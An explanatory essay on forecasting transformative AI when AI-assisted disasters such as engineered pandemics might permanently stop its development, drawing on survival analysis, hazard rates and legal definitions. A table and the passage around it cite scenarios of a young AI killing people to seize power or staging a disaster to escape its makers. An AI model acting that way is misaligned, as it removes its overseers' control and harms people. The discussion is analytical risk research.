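# Catastrophes caused by weaker AI that could stop transformative AI from being built

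## The idea and the terms it needs

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people who worry about it focus on what it might do once it exists. A smaller group of writers has looked at the years before then, when AI can already help someone do great harm but can't yet remake the economy. A disaster in those years could be bad enough to prevent transformative AI from ever being built.

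Suppose a person who wants to start a pandemic knows some biology, but not enough to succeed. An AI model that cannot run a company and has little effect on the economy can still answer hard questions well, and with its help the person succeeds. The disease kills a large share of the world's population. Making advanced chips takes a long chain of specialised suppliers and a fairly small number of engineers who know how to run the machines, and within a few years too few of either remain. The last data centres wear out. The survivors rebuild farms, towns and eventually some industry, but never the industry that trains large AI models. Transformative AI is never built, so every forecast that gave a year for its arrival turns out to be wrong.

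A stopping catastrophe is a disaster like this one, after which nobody ever builds transformative AI. If the survivors had restarted the chip industry after forty years and gone on to build transformative AI, the same pandemic would have been a setback. Some disasters are hard to classify, but the difference matters a great deal for forecasting because a setback only delays transformative AI.

### Two meanings of "transformative"

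The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving. He roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tended to underestimate how large a change he meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or the two world wars.

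The other meaning concerns what the AI can do and what it costs. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked entrants about AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. One contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), calls this "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and interprets it strictly. On this reading, the systems must already be at work on a large scale for less than $25 an hour. Self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not meet the standard, and neither would an AI that outperformed people at every task if it cost too much to use.

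Many writers treat the two meanings as one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, then quotes Karnofsky's line about revolutions as another way of saying this. But an AI can fit one meaning without the other. If an AI did research in only one branch of science, but did it well enough to set off a new industrial revolution, it would be transformative by impact without being able to do nearly all work. An AI could also be able to do nearly all work but have no impact because governments keep it locked in a laboratory. Karnofsky recognized this problem and added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet by doing all the work of the scientists behind such a revolution, by doing the majority of 2016's jobs at about human cost,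 or by driving the transition itself through something like surveillance or autonomous weapons. He also conceded that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

Pre-transformative AI, or weaker AI, is everything below the threshold, and it may be very capable. For example, it may be capable but too expensive for wide use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI's price hardly matters when it needs to perform some exceptional and terrible task only once. So an AI too expensive to replace an accountant could still be cheap enough for a group planning an attack.

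A demanding definition of transformative AI also lengthens the period in which a stopping catastrophe could happen. In a 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review of forecasts for the research organisation RAND, reports that the same survey's middle estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. Other forecasts have since moved much earlier.

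### Hazard rates

To talk about which of two events comes first, it helps to borrow some vocabulary from medical statistics. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, give the standard form: the hazard at time t, multiplied by a very short interval, is the probability that the event falls in that interval if it has not come before t. Adding up the hazard over a stretch of time gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability that the event has happened by the end of the stretch is

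P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard of some disaster is 2% per year for twenty years, the cumulative hazard is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and the probability of the disaster is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The probability is less than 40% because each year's 2% applies only to the worlds that have escaped so far, which become fewer over time. The order of the years doesn't affect the total. A hazard of 1% for the first ten years and 3% for the next ten also adds up to 0.4 and gives 33%. For a hazard that grows as AI improves, the probability therefore depends on the area under the whole curve, and today's level may be a poor guide to that area.

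### Competing risks

A competing risk is an event that, if it comes first, prevents the event of interest from ever happening. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a woman with breast cancer who might later develop ovarian cancer but could die of breast cancer first. A researcher estimating how many such patients will develop ovarian cancer has to count a woman who dies first as someone who never will. The common mistake is to treat her like a patient who left the study and might still develop the disease.

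The mistake can be large. Satagopan and colleagues studied 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder that raises the risk of both blood cancer and early death. During the study, 120 developed blood cancer and 199 died without developing it. Treating those 199 as patients who had dropped out of the study gives a 47.8% chance of blood cancer by age 40, while accounting for their deaths properly gives 31.8%. The two methods nearly agree at age 10, when few had died (6.3% against 5.9%), and the gap widens with age. The researchers also estimated the risk of death from breast cancer in 305 women treated for it, with death from any other cause as the competing risk. Only 25 women died of other causes, and the two estimates differed by one percentage point after fifteen years.

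In the forecasting problem, the arrival of transformative AI corresponds to the blood cancer, and a stopping catastrophe to death before the cancer develops. AI progress resembles the anaemia because it may raise both hazards.

### Why a forecast needs a "never"

A forecast that spreads 100% of its probability over calendar years, however far into the future, implies that transformative AI will certainly arrive. Competing risks make that claim hard to defend. As an invented example, if the yearly hazard is a constant 5% for transformative AI and a constant 1% for a stopping catastrophe, transformative AI comes first with probability 5/(5 + 1), about 83%, and the remaining 17% belongs to "never". The near-term forecast changes less. Counting the catastrophe lowers the chance of transformative AI within twenty years from 63% to 58%.

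The best-known surveys of AI researchers deliberately exclude the possibility that a catastrophe halts progress. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. An earlier survey, which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran in 2011, put the condition more bluntly, as "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Grace and colleagues kept the 2012 wording, and they summarised their 1,714 answers with gamma distributions, which put all of their probability on finite dates. Their middle estimate of 2047 therefore assumes that no such catastrophe happens first.

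That is a reasonable question for AI researchers, who have no special expertise in pandemics or war. But the date is misleading when people quote it without the condition.

Even with catastrophes ruled out, 1.2% of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey ticked "never" for the 10% mark, 4.1% for the 50% mark and 16.5% for the 90% mark. About one expert in six therefore thought the probability would never reach 90%. The averages exclude these answers. These respondents presumably had technical obstacles in mind, but a permanent ban or an asteroid could also lead to "never". So could stopping catastrophes that AI helps to cause, which forecasters have paid little attention to. Sarma and colleagues say their review mostly assumes that present trends will persist. They list technical plateaus, shortages of computing power, tight credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of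 another "AI winter", a long slump in research, but they do not list a disaster.

### Four premises

The case for taking the possibility seriously needs four premises:

1. Weaker AI can help cause a very large disaster.
2. AI progress makes such a disaster more likely.
3. Such a disaster could end AI development for good.
4. It could come before AI crosses the transformative threshold.

The first premise depends on uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than with other tools. A pandemic that its makers could have started just as easily with a textbook would not support the premise. Forecasters do expect AI to cause serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from that May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median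 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, was 70%. But an event that closed the world's chip factories would be many orders of magnitude larger than one that killed 50 people, so we can infer very little about its probability from these forecasts.

If the second premise is true, progress toward transformative AI also raises the chance that it will never be built, so forecasting its arrival separately from the risk of catastrophe will be misleading. If the premise is false, the risk still exists, but a forecaster can estimate it separately, as with asteroid impacts, and then combine the two estimates.

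The third premise is probably the hardest to believe. The Black Death and the world wars did not end technological development, and people who survive a disaster usually want their technology back. To stop transformative AI from being built, a disaster would have to be far worse than those or turn survivors against AI permanently. The fourth premise is less plausible the sooner transformative AI arrives.

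### Where the idea comes from

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote both of the early surveys, argued in the early 2000s that other global dangers might strike if superintelligent AI did not come in time to prevent them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished state risks, which build up while the world stays at a given level of technology, from step risks, which come with each advance to a new level. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to AI. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves more time for nuclear war and engineered disease to happen. In this view, the other dangers come mostly from outside AI, and AI is a way to remove them.

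In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger also consider disasters that AI could cause long before superintelligence. They define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation. They classify catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the disaster, and argue that a different kind dominates at each level of power.

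| Level of AI | What it is | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Cannot improve itself; may be superhuman in one domain | Infrastructure accidents, misuse in biotechnology, drone swarms |
| Young | Around or somewhat above human level, and improving itself | AI kills people to take power, or stages a disaster to escape its makers |
| Mature | Controls the world | AI pursues a worthless goal, two AIs fight a cold war, or the AI breaks down |

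The table is based on the idea that an AI's power determines what it needs from people. A narrow system depends on humans, so the danger comes from terrorists, careless operators and governments in an arms race. Turchin and Denkenberger think that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably be useless against this danger. A young AI's owners could switch it off, so it has reasons to fight, whatever its final goal. Only a mature AI is powerful enough for its final goal to determine what happens to everyone.

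A catastrophe of the first kind would prevent those in the later rows, so the rows are competing risks. The boundaries between rows do not quite match the transformative threshold, because Turchin and Denkenberger divide narrow from young AI by self-improvement, not by effect on the economy. They expected the danger to peak later, between the first self-improving AI and the point when AI gains global power, and they doubted that malicious software attacking a single domain could cause extinction. Their paper supports the first premise as a possibility, but they did not try to estimate how likely the scenarios are relative to one another.

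Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast whether transformative AGI would arrive by 2043, the deadline in a contest question. The steps they included were partly about avoiding derailment by war, pandemic and economic depression. They argued that a world close to transformative AGI would face higher risks of war and engineered pandemics than it otherwise would, and a lower risk from natural pandemics. Their estimates count any disaster that delays arrival past 2043, so they do not separate setbacks from stopping catastrophes.

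## Which disasters count

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions written by users. *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* is about deaths within a three-month period, and its few traders put the chance at 5%. A commenter, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought the most likely way for AI to kill that many people, but not everyone, was for somebody to build a pandemic using AI short of superintelligence, and asked whether that would even count.

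Someone forecasting transformative AI has to decide how much AI must contribute to a disaster for it to count as caused by AI, whether the AI involved was still below the threshold for transformative AI, and whether the disaster ended AI development or only delayed it. Two people who agree about what will happen can still give very different forecasts if they draw these lines differently.

### How much AI must contribute

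AI plays a different part in each of three hypothetical disasters. In the first, a trained virologist starts a pandemic after using a chatbot to summarise papers available in any university library. In the second, a novice starts a pandemic that would have been impossible for them without months of help from an AI model. In the third, every AI system on both sides works as its makers intended, but a great power bombs a rival's data centres because it fears falling behind permanently, and the war turns nuclear.

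Some forecasting questions count only disasters in which an AI system goes wrong. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes deaths that result from human decisions with AI as a mere tool, such as in war. It also requires behaviour that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted, so an accident they foresaw and ignored doesn't count. None of the three disasters passes this test, so the market's 10% chance of such an event before 2040 is a poor guide to what people might do with weaker AI.

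The *Ragnarök Question Series* on the forecasting site Metaculus has a looser rule. It covers catastrophes that shrink the human population by at least 10% within five years. In June 2026, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to an AI failure. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post comparing many such questions, the catastrophe must result "principally" from the deployment of AI systems. That word is hard to apply to the novice's pandemic. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an accident typically combines errors at several levels, from missing regulation down to the operator, but that most accidents have one main contributor. In a deliberate pandemic, that is presumably the person who released the disease.

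The counterfactual test handles this case better. It attributes a disaster to AI only if the disaster would not have happened without AI, so it counts the novice's pandemic but not the virologist's. A Metaculus question on near-extinction uses a version of this test, requiring that the event would have been impossible or extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. The one-year limit is odd, though, because it might exclude a disaster caused by a group that got essential help from AI and then waited two years before acting.

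The war is harder to classify. Without AI the two powers would have had no data centres to fight over, which suggests that AI caused the war. But we could also apply the test by asking whether the disaster would have been much less likely if the AI had unexpectedly failed. If the rival's best system had secretly stopped working the week before, the attacker would still have sent its bombers, because it was acting on a belief about that system. So the war counts if "AI" includes people's expectations of the technology, but may not if it means a particular system.

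California's SB 53 draws a similar line (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers foreseeable risks that a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

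The law excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model, which rules out the virologist's pandemic. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a war in which every system obeys its operators would probably not fit the list anyway. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same exclusions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's law also has a size limit, so the pandemic would fall outside it if the novice had used a smaller model, although the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

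The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest definition. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, an AI incident is one in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. All three examples could qualify, even the war, because the development of AI indirectly led to it.

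| Test | Chatbot used only for reading | Pandemic impossible without AI | War over AI, no malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts on its own, against expectations | No | No | No |
| AI is the principal cause | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Disaster would not have happened without AI | No | Yes | Depends on what "AI" means |
| Material contribution, under California's law | No | Yes, if the model is large enough | Probably not |
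| AI contributes directly or indirectly | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |

These choices affect the published numbers. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares two Manifold questions. One requires 100,000 deaths before 2029 and excludes cases where AI follows an authorised person's orders. The other requires a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, and also counts misuse and conflict. Traders gave the second a higher probability, 32%, probably in part because it covers more causes and because economic damage alone is enough.

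A question about catastrophe that counts economic damage could, read literally, resolve "yes" because of a fall in share prices. A reader of the post asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular would count. The post's author replied that most of the questions explicitly excluded it but two did not, though the writers of those two probably had something more direct in mind.

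### Counting only the risk that AI adds

All these tests give a single verdict on a whole disaster. A graded alternative counts only the share of the risk that AI adds. Climate scientists use this approach to estimate how much global warming contributed to a particular heatwave. A presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, sets out three probabilities for an event Y and a possible cause X:

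- **Necessary causation (PN):** the probability that Y would not have happened without X, given that both happened.
- **Sufficient causation (PS):** the probability that Y would have happened with X, given that neither happened.
- **Necessary and sufficient causation (PNS):** the probability that Y would happen with X and would not happen without it.

Suppose the chance of a huge pandemic this decade is p₀ without AI and p₁ with it. If the two worlds differ only in AI, and AI never prevents a pandemic that would otherwise have happened, then

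PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

PNS = p₁ − p₀

Suppose AI raises the probability of a pandemic from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 1.5%. PN is then one third, meaning that if a pandemic happens, there is a one-in-three chance that it would not have happened without AI. PS is only about 0.5%, because adding AI to a world that would have escaped a pandemic rarely causes one. PN agrees with the counterfactual test in the extreme cases. It is close to zero when a chatbot only saves a virologist some reading, because p₁ is almost equal to p₀, and it is 1 when nobody could have started the pandemic without AI, because p₀ is zero.

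The graded measure also prevents a common kind of double counting. A forecaster might add a 1% risk of "ordinary" pandemics to a 1.5% risk of "pandemics in a world with AI" and get 2.5%, but the total is 1.5% because the second figure already includes the first. Similarly, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that China has stated its intention to take Taiwan, so some risk of war over the island would exist without advanced AI. Only the increase they expect from advanced AI counts as AI's contribution.

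Finding p₀ and p₁ is the hard part. Climate scientists can run a weather model many times under different conditions, and one study in the presentation simulated a hundred times as many winters as there were between 1981 and 2015. But nobody can rerun history with and without chatbots, so a forecaster has to estimate both numbers by judgement. AI may also help people make vaccines, so p₁ could be lower than p₀.

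Identifying AI's role in a disaster helps forecasters work out which part of the risk should change as AI improves. Someone who only wants to know whether transformative AI will arrive could ignore the cause, since an asteroid that ended AI development would have the same effect as a pandemic that AI made possible.

### When the disaster is itself the transformation

Karnofsky's impact definition does not require the transition to be good. If a weak AI model helps someone start a pandemic that ends civilisation, the world changes at least as much as it did in the industrial revolution. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model was transformative AI.

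Counting disasters caused by weaker AI as arrivals of transformative AI turns a competing event into the event being forecast. In the earlier example, with yearly hazards of 5% for arrival and 1% for catastrophe, the probability that transformative AI never arrives was about 17%. If weaker AI is responsible for half of the catastrophe hazard, that probability falls to 0.5/6, or about 8%. If weaker AI is responsible for all of it, the probability falls to zero and transformative AI is certain to arrive, though in some of those worlds almost nobody survives.

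The capability definition does not have this problem. An AI would not meet it just by helping to start a pandemic, because it would still need to be able to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as humans. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note, wiping out life is not an economically useful task, so being able to do it does not count towards the definition. However, the contest's organisers wrote that their real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, and someone with that interest might prefer to count the pandemic.

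The definitions conflict most for catastrophes that stop transformative AI from being built. By Muehlhauser's measures, even the Black Death changed the world much less than the industrial revolution did, so an AI model that caused a pandemic killing 5% of humanity would probably not count as transformative. But a disaster bad enough to prevent anyone from ever rebuilding the AI industry would almost certainly change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which would make the AI that caused it transformative. The main exception is a smaller disaster that leads to a permanent ban on AI, which could stop transformative AI without changing the world that much.

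One way to resolve the conflict is to measure impact by economic growth. Under one such rule, transformative AI has arrived when world output in a single year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Neither a collapse nor a partial recovery can meet that standard, because output has to pass its old peak. The drawback is that someone who asks when AI will change everything and is told "probably never" may not realise that the answer includes worlds that AI helped destroy. A forecaster can avoid this by giving the probability of those worlds separately.

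In the opposite case, transformative AI itself releases the pandemic. This could kill everyone, but it cannot prevent transformative AI from arriving, because it has already arrived. In the medical comparison, this is a patient who develops blood cancer and later dies. Many well-known estimates of AI risk mostly concern this kind of disaster. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Manifold traders gave a 32% chance of human extinction if superintelligence is developed by 2030. Subtracting that 32% from the probability of transformative AI would wrongly remove worlds in which it arrived.

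Some cases are borderline, such as the young AI in Turchin and Denkenberger's table that stages a disaster to escape its makers. If it could already do nearly all valuable work cheaply, a definition based on ability alone would count it as transformative. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require large-scale use as well as ability, so by their definition a laboratory AI that ended civilisation before its release would have prevented transformative AI.

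### How close AI is in December 2026

No AI system clearly meets either definition in December 2026. AI can do much skilled work in software and mathematics, but people still drive most lorries, nurse the sick and build houses. Nobody has shown that AI can take over nearly all such work for what it costs to employ people. World output is also growing far more slowly than 15% a year.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are among those who considered the threshold distant. In 2023 they multiplied ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. These included 60% for inventing the necessary algorithms, 40% for making AI learn faster than humans, and 16% for getting the cost below $25 an hour. Progress since then makes all three look too low, at least for desk work. But setting all three to 100% and keeping their other numbers still gives only about 10%. The remaining steps include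 cheap, capable robots (60%), a massive increase in the production of chips and power (46%), and avoiding several kinds of derailment.

Other forecasters thought the threshold might be close. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus and Manifold users put the probability of AGI before 2030, just over three years from now, at around 50% or higher. They were using easier definitions than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and the post warns that the criteria of the main Metaculus question don't exactly match what most people would call AGI. The 2047 estimate from the survey by Grace and colleagues falls in between, although the researchers answered in 2023.

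One can also argue that AI has already passed the threshold. Chatbots that can discuss almost any subject may count as AGI in one sense, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly say that cheap but uneven AGI falls short of transformative AGI. The argument is easier to make under the impact definition, because the AI that begins a transition may exist years before the transition shows up in economic statistics. An observer in 2026 could plausibly hold that current systems will turn out to have started one. If they are right, then under this definition a later disaster could still ruin the world, but it could no longer prevent transformative AI from arriving.

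### Stopped or only delayed

Extinction is the clearest example of a catastrophe that would stop transformative AI from being built. The Metaculus question on near-extinction sets its limit at 5,000 survivors, and *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites an analysis with a median estimate of 4,169 for the smallest population a species needs to survive. The usual thresholds for a "global catastrophe" are much less severe. A 10% fall in population would leave more than seven billion people, and even a 95% fall would leave about 400 million, roughly the world population in the fourteenth century. It is uncertain whether 400 million survivors would ever rebuild the chip industry.

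A collapse without recovery would also stop transformative AI, but nobody could confirm at the time that it was permanent. Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, describes a similar problem at the Forecasting Research Institute. The team wanted to use a definition of existential catastrophe close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but they struggled to find satisfying criteria for deciding when that had happened or when a dystopia was "unrecoverable".

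Stopping catastrophes are also different from existential catastrophes. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, considers definitions based on the loss of value or of humanity's potential, which cover outcomes other than extinction. A permanent dictatorship that kept its data centres running might be an existential catastrophe, but it would not stop transformative AI. If the world permanently banned advanced AI after a disaster and went on to flourish, it would never get transformative AI, though this might not be an existential catastrophe by every definition.

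A ban counts as a stopping catastrophe only if it lasts forever, wherever someone could build transformative AI. A ban with a constant 1% chance per year of failing has about a 37% chance of surviving for a century, but it is certain to fail eventually unless humanity dies out first. To have a real chance of lasting forever, a ban must become harder to break over time. If its cumulative hazard of failing is 0.1 in the first decade and halves in each decade after that, the total hazard over all time is 0.2, and the probability that the ban never fails is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The same reasoning applies to a collapsed civilisation's chance of recovery.

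If a war destroyed the world's advanced chip factories and they took ten years to replace, that would be a setback. If the yearly hazard of transformative AI is 5% and the war reduces it to zero for ten years, the chance of transformative AI within twenty years falls from 63% to 39%, but the chance that it eventually arrives does not change. A stopping catastrophe today would reduce both chances to zero.

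In a forecast with an end date, a setback counts as a failure if it delays transformative AI past that date. A ten-year delay would push transformative AI past 2043 if it would otherwise have arrived in 2038, but not if it would have arrived in 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 10% chance of a severe depression within twenty years and a 50% chance that a depression would delay transformative AGI past 2043, so they subtract 5% for depressions.

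## Why the risks cannot be treated as independent

Multiplying the chance that transformative AI would arrive if nothing could stop it by the chance that no stopping catastrophe happens gives too low a forecast, because it leaves out cases where the catastrophe comes after transformative AI has arrived. With the earlier invented hazards of 5% a year for transformative AI and 1% a year for a stopping catastrophe, the first chance is 63% over twenty years and the second is 82%. Their product is 52%, but the correct chance that transformative AI arrives in that time is 58%.

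Counting only disasters that come before transformative AI fixes this mistake. But the example also assumed that the disaster's hazard would be 1% a year however much AI had progressed. If weaker AI can help cause the disaster, the hazard depends on how far AI has advanced, and so does the arrival of transformative AI. Someone who changes their mind about the speed of AI progress should therefore change both forecasts.

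### Capability as a shared cause

Let A(t) be the level of AI capability at time t, on a scale where 0 is today's level and 1 is the threshold for transformative AI. Let T be the time when A reaches 1. A single number is a simplification, because an AI model could become dangerous in biology years before robots can do most manual work, but it is enough to show how the two events are connected.

Let h(A) be the hazard of a stopping catastrophe when capability is at level A. To find the chance of reaching the threshold, cut the time before T into short intervals of length Δt. The chance of getting through one interval safely is about 1 − h(A)Δt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

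P(threshold reached) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(A(t)) dt)

The integral is the cumulative hazard H from before, except that the hazard at each moment now depends on capability. The integral stops at T because a disaster after T cannot prevent transformative AI from arriving.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same form for technology in general and for catastrophes that kill everyone or do comparable permanent damage. They also rewrite the integral over levels of technology. In the notation here,

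H = ∫₀¹ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Each level of AI capability adds risk equal to its hazard rate multiplied by the time AI spends at that level. A dangerous level that AI passes through in a month adds little, while a mildly dangerous level where AI stays for ten years can add a lot. This calculation treats the danger as a state risk, which builds up over time. Faster progress can reduce state risk by shortening the time spent at each level, but it does not necessarily reduce step risk, which comes with each advance.

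Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a model of this kind to a later stage of AI development. Capability runs from 0, when a model automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard depends on capability, how fast it is rising and what safety researchers have learned. The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, so Gan's probabilities don't carry over to a pandemic that someone starts with the help of weaker AI, but the timing is still informative. At full speed, AI goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of that scale, which AI crosses in the last three months.

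### Machines that wear out or jam

Reliability engineers have a model with this structure. *Reliability analysis of systems subject to mutually dependent competing failure processes* (Yousefi and Coit, 2019) uses the example of a hydraulic servo valve, in which a spool slides inside a sleeve to control the flow of oil. The sliding parts wear down, and the valve fails when the wear passes a limit. Dirt in the oil can also lock the spool, and a severe enough lock breaks the valve before it wears out.

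The two kinds of failure are connected because a valve locks more often as it wears. With Yousefi and Coit's values, a valve at its wear limit locks about 200 times as often as a new one, not counting the further increase in the rate after each lock. In the AI problem, capability corresponds to wear, the transformative threshold to the wear limit, and a stopping catastrophe to the lock that breaks the valve early.

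*Assessment of the maintenance cost and analysis of availability measures* (Caballé and Castro, 2024) gives the general formula for a machine of this type. The machine wears at random, and any one sudden shock destroys it. Shocks arrive at a rate that depends on the wear so far. Because the wear is random, the shock rate is random too, which makes the shocks a doubly stochastic Poisson process. In an ordinary Poisson process, the rate is fixed in advance.

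For any one path of wear, the chance of escaping a shock is exp(−H), with H added up along that path. The overall chance is the average over all the paths that wear might take. The same step gives the formula for AI when nobody knows how fast capability will rise:

P(threshold reached) = E[exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(A(t)) dt)]

E is the average over possible paths, weighted by how likely each one is. T is inside the brackets because it differs between paths.

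The hazard can jump instead of rising smoothly. In Caballé and Castro's model, the shock rate switches to a higher function once wear reaches a certain level. The hazard of a stopping catastrophe might jump similarly when AI models can first guide a novice through some critical task. The choice between a smooth rise and a jump should rest on the evidence about pandemics, cyberattacks and war.

*Dynamic maintenance policy for systems with repairable components* (Yousefi, Coit and Zhu, 2020) reviews models in which a shock that doesn't destroy a machine adds to its wear or makes it wear faster. Similarly, a disaster too small to end AI development could change its pace. A war might greatly increase government funding for AI, or it might destroy the factories that make the chips. The formula includes these effects only if the forecaster's possible paths for A(t) include some in which they happen.

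### What competing-risk methods assume

It is tempting to say that the standard statistical methods for competing risks fail here because they assume that the risks are independent. This is an overstatement. The standard methods start from the cause-specific hazard, which is the hazard rate of one event for as long as none of its competitors has happened. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, give the probability that event k happens first, and does so by time t, as

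Iₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λₖ(s) S(s) ds

where λₖ(s) is the hazard of event k at time s and S(s) is the probability that nothing has happened by then. The hazards can follow any path over time, and the events do not have to be unrelated. A forecaster can put h(A(t)) into the formula, along any capability path, and the answer is correct for that path.

Independence matters in an older approach that gives each event a latent time, which is when it would happen if nothing else came first. *Competing risks as a multi-state model* (Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, 2002) contrasts this approach with one based on hazards and recommends starting from the hazards. Latent times become necessary to ask what would happen if one of the risks disappeared. To answer that from the hazards alone, a statistician has to assume that removing one risk would leave the others unchanged, and data on which event came first cannot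 test this assumption. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) notes that failure times are rarely independent, and that most approaches therefore work with cause-specific hazards or with the cumulative incidence (Iₖ above).

Estimating the probability of each event separately, as if patients who had the other event had dropped out of the study, can even give impossible results. Putter and colleagues show this with data on 329 men in Amsterdam with HIV. Either an AIDS diagnosis or a switch of the virus to a form with a much worse outlook could come first. The separate estimates after 13 years were 56.7% for AIDS and 49.6% for the switch, which add up to more than 100%. The cumulative incidence formula gives 40.8% and 37.5%.

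A forecast of transformative AI can go wrong if it combines one group's estimate of when AI will arrive with another group's estimate of the risk of engineered pandemics, without checking whether both groups assumed the same future. Multiplying probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the ones before it, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to ensure with the ten probabilities they multiplied.

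The other mistake is to tie the disaster's hazard to the calendar, as in "1% a year in the early 2030s", and then use it for every possible speed of AI progress. This matters only because the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. If the path of AI capability were known in advance, each date would correspond to one level of capability, so a hazard that depended on the date would give the same answer as one that depended on capability.

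Hazards also give a better way to model the chance that an event never happens. Some medical researchers use "cure models", which assume that a fraction of patients will never have the event in question. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, argue that it is more natural to ask what happens to those patients instead. They studied 1,406 people with acute myeloid leukaemia who had received bone marrow transplants. A cure model put the chance of never relapsing at 87% for patients over 30 and 84% for younger ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and although it suggested that age helps, many older patients never relapsed because they died first. Their hazard of dying in remission was about 2.2 times that of the younger patients.

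A survey respondent who answers "never" for transformative AI is doing something like fitting a cure model. Putter and Andersen would advise instead estimating the hazards of the events that would prevent it, and calculating the probability of "never" from those.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how much the choice of method matters. Suppose that capability rises from 0 to 1 at a constant speed, and that the hazard of a stopping catastrophe rises exponentially with capability, from 0.1% a year today to 2% a year at the threshold:

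h(A) = 0.1% × 20^A

Halfway to the threshold the hazard is only 0.45% a year, because exponential growth puts most of the increase near the end. The cumulative hazard is

H = T × (2% − 0.1%) / ln 20 ≈ 0.0063 × T

If the threshold is ten years away, the cumulative hazard H is about 0.063 and the chance of being stopped is 6.1%. A forecaster who assumed today's hazard of 0.1% a year would hold for the whole decade would get 1.0%. About four fifths of the cumulative hazard comes in the second half of the decade, when the forecaster's figure is most out of date.

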